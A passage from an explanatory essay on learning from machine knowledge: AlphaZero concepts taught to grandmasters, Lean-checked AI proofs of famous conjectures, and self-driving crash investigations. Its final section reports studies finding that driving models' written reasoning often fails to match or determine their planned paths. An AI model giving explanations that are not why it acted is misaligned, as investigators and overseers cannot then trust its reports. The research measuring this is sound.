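Many directions can satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move, to avoid concepts it had learned early on.

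Unlike a probe, this method uses AlphaZero's preferences instead of labels, so it can find concepts that nobody has named. It also finds many useless ones, including directions that fit only one position, but two filters removed most of them.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

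The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and on the same number from human games. They then found the main directions in which the activity varied in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than an equal number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates. Since the test compares games, it would also let through an idea that players know but rarely get to use.

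### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's strongest chess players. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in place of a name or definition. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then saw them again with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

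| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. On the concept that includes the bishop's detour, one grandmaster went from zero to two correct answers out of four.

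The study had no control group, so the grandmasters might have scored higher on the second set of puzzles even without the teaching, for instance because those puzzles were easier. They may also have learned AlphaZero's general style of play rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues addressed this possibility for the student programs by training some of them on random positions, but they didn't do the same with the grandmasters. The average gain is also very uncertain because there were only four players, one of whom improved by a single puzzle.

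The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the last round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. On one concept, which involves valuing space above material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the teaching but missed it afterwards. The grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because Black could try to stay a pawn ahead.

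What the successful pupils learned is hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop's detour as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description fits a large share of good chess moves, so the pupils must have learned most of the concept from the examples.

### Rules in the language of chess players

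An explicit rule would be more precise. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) write chess tactics as rules of logic. Their rule for a fork, which any club player could follow, is roughly to move a piece to a square from which it attacks two opposing pieces.

They had a program learn rules of this form from 1,297 moves by beginners in online games. The rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did, as measured with the chess engine Stockfish. They also trained a network to write short programs that control an agent in a simple grid world. Its best programs matched or beat those of an earlier method on five of six tasks. The network tried at most 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried between 295 and 30,278. They didn't test whether any of this helps people play better, leaving that for future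 work.

Krishnan and colleagues require a learned strategy to fit the player's mental model, a requirement that might keep out new ideas. They admit it is unclear how to measure the fit and propose substitutes such as the size of the rule. In practice, the restriction comes from the vocabulary, because people chose terms like "attacks" and every rule must be built from them.

This may not be much of a restriction, because a language of familiar terms can express unfamiliar combinations. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from human principles. Ramstead and colleagues could make the same argument about their simple object models, which are supposed to combine freely. But a rule for the bishop's detour would need conditions about pawns, kings, open lines and the value of a queen, and a player would struggle to apply it during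 a game. Learning from beginners' moves also wouldn't produce such a rule.

### Words for what machines know

Chess players cope with complicated patterns by naming them. Once a pupil knows what a fork is, the coach can say "watch out for the fork" without defining it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose doing the same for people and AI systems. They start from the premise that the two have different concepts, and conclude that people and AI systems need new words, both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

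A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. Researchers can therefore add a word by adding a new list and training its numbers until the word has the intended effect. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated this with two new words. One let them control the length of a model's answers, and the other made the answers more varied when they sampled several.

People already understood length and variety, so these two words show how to give a machine a human concept more than how to learn a concept from a machine. Teaching a machine's concept to a person, such as a grandmaster, is harder because the person has to learn it from examples, whereas researchers can give a machine a new word by adjusting a list of numbers. If a kitchen robot called thin-walled things "glimp", a cook who had seen only china examples would probably think the word meant china.

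Even so, "glimp" has one advantage over "fragile", because the cook has no prior beliefs about the word and so won't read the rest of the human concept of fragility into it. McDermott's G0034 had the same advantage.

### A proof in 17 million lines

Mathematicians already share an exact language with machines. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, every term has a fixed definition and a computer checks every step. A person and a program can't interpret the same line differently, as the cook and the robot can with "fragile".

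On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the number of primes up to n can stray from its expected value by not much more than √n. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and Lean code but no paper. The code has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

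People can know that the hypothesis is true without reading the proof. The organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof within a day. Aaronson notes that several AI results without Lean certificates have had to be retracted, but so far none with certificates have. Yet the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in an interview that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

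The proof's length is a poor guide to how complicated the underlying idea is. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge made the proof long partly as a joke, having decided he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

### Why the answer is six

A much smaller example shows how someone can follow every step of a proof without grasping why the result holds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. Gowers took the differences between neighbouring cubes, and then the differences between those differences:

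| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

Gowers discovered from examples that nth powers always lead to a row in which every number is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For cubes, that number is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

Anybody who remembers school algebra can prove the result for cubes. Each number in the last row is

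(n + 3)³ − 3(n + 2)³ + 3(n + 1)³ − n³,

and if you multiply out the brackets, everything cancels except 6. Every step is easy to check, but you would have no idea what to expect from fourth powers.

Another proof is based on the highest power. Each round of differences lowers that power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old exponent, so n³ becomes 3n² plus smaller terms, then 6n plus a constant, then 6. A reader who understands this can predict that fourth powers end in 24, that doubling all the cubes doubles the 6, and that adding n² to each cube leaves the 6 unchanged. Lean would accept either proof, but only the second helps much with questions about what would happen if something were different, which people also want a causal model to answer.

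In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal apply this distinction to their whole profession. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI solutions often appear in a rush, with no time to write them up properly or isolate the new ideas. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, likewise lists both understanding and certainty as things that proofs provide, but the Riemann proof has so far provided only certainty.

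The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument is a proof only if people can understand it. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof", because other mathematicians can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis in their own work whether or not they call the code that established it a proof.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a better objection in one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the classification of finite simple groups was written over several decades and runs to thousands of pages, so no individual can fully absorb it. That is true, but each of those pages had an author who presumably understood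 it, whereas nobody has read through the Riemann code.

### A proof that experts understood

Two weeks earlier, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had announced another AI proof, which experts understood quickly. It settles a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

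f = 0.1 + 0.5x<sub>4</sub> + 0.2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + 0.1x<sub>3</sub>.

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. It is 0.25 for x<sub>4</sub> and 0.01 for x<sub>3</sub>. For x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> it is 0.02 each, because flipping one changes f only when the other is 1. The conjecture, which has since been proved, is roughly that if such a polynomial varies a fair amount and each of its terms multiplies only a few bits, then at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are.

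This limits what quantum computers can do. The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" to a question about a string of bits is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the probability hardly varies. On most random strings, it gets a good estimate without reading exponentially more bits than the quantum computer does. A reader can understand this argument without seeing a proof of the conjecture.

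PSI's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean verified it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August, read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because Lean had verified it and human experts had understood it.

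Lean accepted both proofs, so the shared language doesn't explain why one is easier to understand. PSI also published a paper with its proof, which builds on ideas that specialists already knew, including work by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang. The Riemann proof came without a paper and with a lot of padding, and mathematicians have had only about two weeks to study it. Aaronson expects they will probably need years to reconstruct its ideas.

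What the learners already knew probably mattered too. Blanc and colleagues had just worked on a closely related problem, and Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's ideas might be just beyond what such players could find on their own. Both cases suggest that people can learn an idea from a machine if they are already close to having it, but few users of a household robot would be that close.

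Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, distinguishes a result's "first proof" from its "right proof" and wants mathematicians to give more credit for the work of getting from one to the other. This distinction bears on Ruthenis's plan for a world model that people could study like a textbook of new physics. A program that a machine has compressed from data might resemble a first proof, in that it contains everything but still has to be turned into a textbook.

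Until then, people would have less reason to rely on it than mathematicians have to rely on the Riemann proof. A program like Lean could check that a plan follows from the rule that steel cups survive a fall, but someone would have to drop steel cups to test whether the rule is true.

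## Accident records from self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies test their software's rules on public roads. When a test ends in a crash, government investigators sometimes publish what the software had predicted. The industry uses explicit object models and large learned networks, so its accident records show how much each kind helps people find out what went wrong.

A modular driving system detects objects with cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), classifies each one, tracks it, predicts its path, and plans a route that avoids those paths. Each step passes a readable result to the next, such as "bicycle, 40 metres ahead, moving left". An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into driving commands, and training determines what its inner layers represent.

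Many current systems are mixtures, in which one network may plan the driving and also list objects for the driver's display or write a sentence explaining its plan. The list or sentence that people read may have had no influence on the steering.

### Nine labels in under five seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour. An employee at the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

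Uber's software was modular. It classified every object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the class to assign the object a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software predicted it would stay where it was.

The software also used an object's earlier positions, its tracking history, but discarded them whenever the object's class changed. Suppose something is 6 metres to the left of the car's path, and half a second later it is 5.3 metres away. The two positions show that it is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will be in front of the car in a little under four seconds. The second position alone doesn't show that it is moving.

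| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as are all later classes) | None yet | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Used | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Discarded at each switch | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
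| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Used | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | In the car's lane |

The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before the crash, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms, before it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

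The line at 2.5 seconds is the most instructive because "bicycle" was a reasonable label for a woman pushing a bicycle, and the car still had room to stop. It did not brake because the software predicted that the bicycle would travel along its lane. The car was about 47 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber's limits let the braking build up to 7 m/s² over 1.4 seconds, during which the car would have covered 26 metres and slowed to 15 metres per second. It would then have needed another 15²/(2 × 7) = 16 metres to stop, or 42 in all.

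### What the labels explained

Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded, which investigators used to build their timeline. Because the classes and paths had familiar names, the investigators could compare each one with what was on the road. If the software had used unnamed numbers instead, someone would first have had to work out how to read them. The investigators found that the software kept discarding the woman's earlier positions, and that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

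The explanation also indicated what to fix. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, and reported that this version recognized a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The newer version contained other changes, and Uber ran the simulation itself, so it isn't clear how much this fix contributed.

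The labels explain the software's mistake, but the accident had other causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the employee was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its poor supervision of the people in its test cars among the contributing factors.

The bad assumption was also built into the labels. In Uber's software, "bicycle" implied movement along a lane, whereas a person who reads the word knows that someone can ride or push a bicycle across a road. The software and the investigators could therefore use the word for the same thing and still draw different conclusions from it. Even the correct label, "pedestrian", might not have been enough, because a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal in the software either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only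 if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

All of this was as readable before the crash as after it. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of its system's limitations. The employee in the car could not have read the labels, because the tablet beside her showed only the route and the car's movement. Being able to explain the error was not enough to prevent it, because someone also had to look for the bad assumption and act on it.

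It could also have come from a simpler safeguard. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this braking on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

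### Tesla crashes in glare and dust

No public record for an end-to-end system seems to be as detailed as this. The best-documented recent case is probably the federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible. Since 2024, Tesla has described FSD as an end-to-end network. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) summarized the first stage of its investigation in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The summary covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. It doesn't describe how the network works, and the fatal crash happened in November 2023, before most customers had the end-to-end version.

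FSD relies entirely on cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". If FSD detected a car and then lost it, the tracking may need repair, but if it never detected the car, the car may have been invisible to the cameras. The summary doesn't specify which fault occurred in which crash, whereas the Tempe timeline shows that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

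Tesla concluded that an update to its system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes that some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla for much more. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests vehicle logs, annotated video, reconstructions of what the driver's display would have shown, and drawings of FSD's planned path with the relevant road users. NHTSA evidently expects that people can recover objects and plans from a heavily learned system. If Tesla can supply these records, investigators will have something closer to the Tempe timeline, but they will still need to know whether the objects on the display were the ones FSD used to plan its path.

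Some questions about a crash can be answered without knowing what the software detected or planned. In June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman in her home. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found from the car's data that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (FSD) by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going faster than 70 miles per hour when it crashed. A record of the pedal was enough to establish the override. The report contains nothing about what FSD had detected or planned.

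### A plain question about a school bus

Waymo's driverless cars sometimes send people questions in ordinary language to get help. On 12 January 2026, one of them stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

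Anyone can find the wrong step in this exchange, and it was a person's mistake. But that mistake explains only one incident, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo had already announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars because of similar incidents. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents in a new federal inquiry happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. It is easy to see that the cars pass stopped school buses, but NHTSA is still trying to find out why.

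### Cars that write down their reasons

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, produce a written reason along with a planned path. To train one, developers need recordings of human driving with a reason attached to each manoeuvre, but the drivers rarely gave any. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes one way to add the reasons afterwards. A program first identifies what the car did, such as slowing down and stopping, from the recording between three seconds before a given moment and six seconds after it. Several models that process both images and text then suggest reasons based on the scene, and the method keeps the one that fits best.

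*XCoT-VLA* acknowledges that the same movement can have different causes. If a traffic light was changing while someone waited at the kerb, the driver could have stopped for either. A model trained on such data may therefore learn to write good explanations of what human drivers did without learning to report what determined its own path.

Developers have tried to make a model's reasoning and actions agree, and *Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews several attempts. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 earns a reward in training when the two match. DriveMA also earns a reward for agreement, and has to name a manoeuvre before it plans the path. Other systems use a monitor that flags or rejects mismatches while the car is driving. Rewards encourage agreement but can't guarantee it. According to *Commit2Drive*, guarantees still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model.

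Published measurements suggest that driving models' written reasoning often doesn't match the paths they plan. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared the steering and acceleration described in models' reasoning with their planned paths. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of all the models tested, but its reasoning fully matched its path in only 14 percent of scenarios. For general-purpose models, which had no special training for driving, the figure was 30 to 39 percent. Asking the general-purpose models to reason in Spanish or Chinese didn't remove the mismatch.

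*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested whether a driving model's path ends on the left when its stated plan is to go left. For two Alpamayo models, the stated direction was almost no help in predicting which side the path ended on. The test uses only the path's endpoint, so it could misjudge a small move to the left on a road that bends right. But another model, AutoVLA, did far better on the same test, so the method can detect agreement where it exists.

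Changing the reasons given to a driving model provides stronger evidence of whether it uses them. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene, some for emergency braking and others for a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths hardly changed as long as the model had a view of the road or a record of its own recent movement. The study concludes that current driving models produce their reasoning alongside the path and do not use it to choose the path.

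Nearly the reverse happened in Tempe, where Uber's labels misidentified the woman but correctly recorded why the car kept going. One of these models could write a reason that describes the road perfectly but isn't why the car acted, which would make it useless to an investigator. However, the studies tested models that researchers can run themselves, not the software in Tesla's or Waymo's cars.

### Who holds the records

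Investigators and the public mostly see what companies give them. After the Katy crash, Tesla published its account within four days, and the NTSB confirmed it about three weeks later, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. In other cases, the public can't check the company's account. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash for which Tesla confirmed in a filing that driver assistance was on, but details are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same problem about federal records of three other crashes.

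Modular systems don't automatically produce better public records, either. The recent crash most like the one in Tempe happened in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road between stopped cars in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but it gives no object labels or predicted paths. This account is preliminary, and more may follow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Phil Koopman expects the final report on the school bus cases to take 12 to 24 months. Recent records are therefore less detailed than the Tempe record partly because the investigations are unfinished.

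The cars also differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Uber's car had lidar, radar and a paid employee at the wheel, while the Teslas in the NHTSA investigation relied on cameras and ordinary drivers. The NTSB examined one crash in depth, and NHTSA looked for a pattern across nine. If the Tempe record is easier to understand, the named objects are one of several reasons. A better test would be to run the same recorded scenes through a modular and an end-to-end system, and ask investigators who had built neither to explain the failures.

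Accident records also leave out the accidents that readable software helped prevent. If an engineer at Uber had noticed in 2017 that the software discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed, the woman in Tempe might have lived, and no agency would have written a report about the prevented accident.
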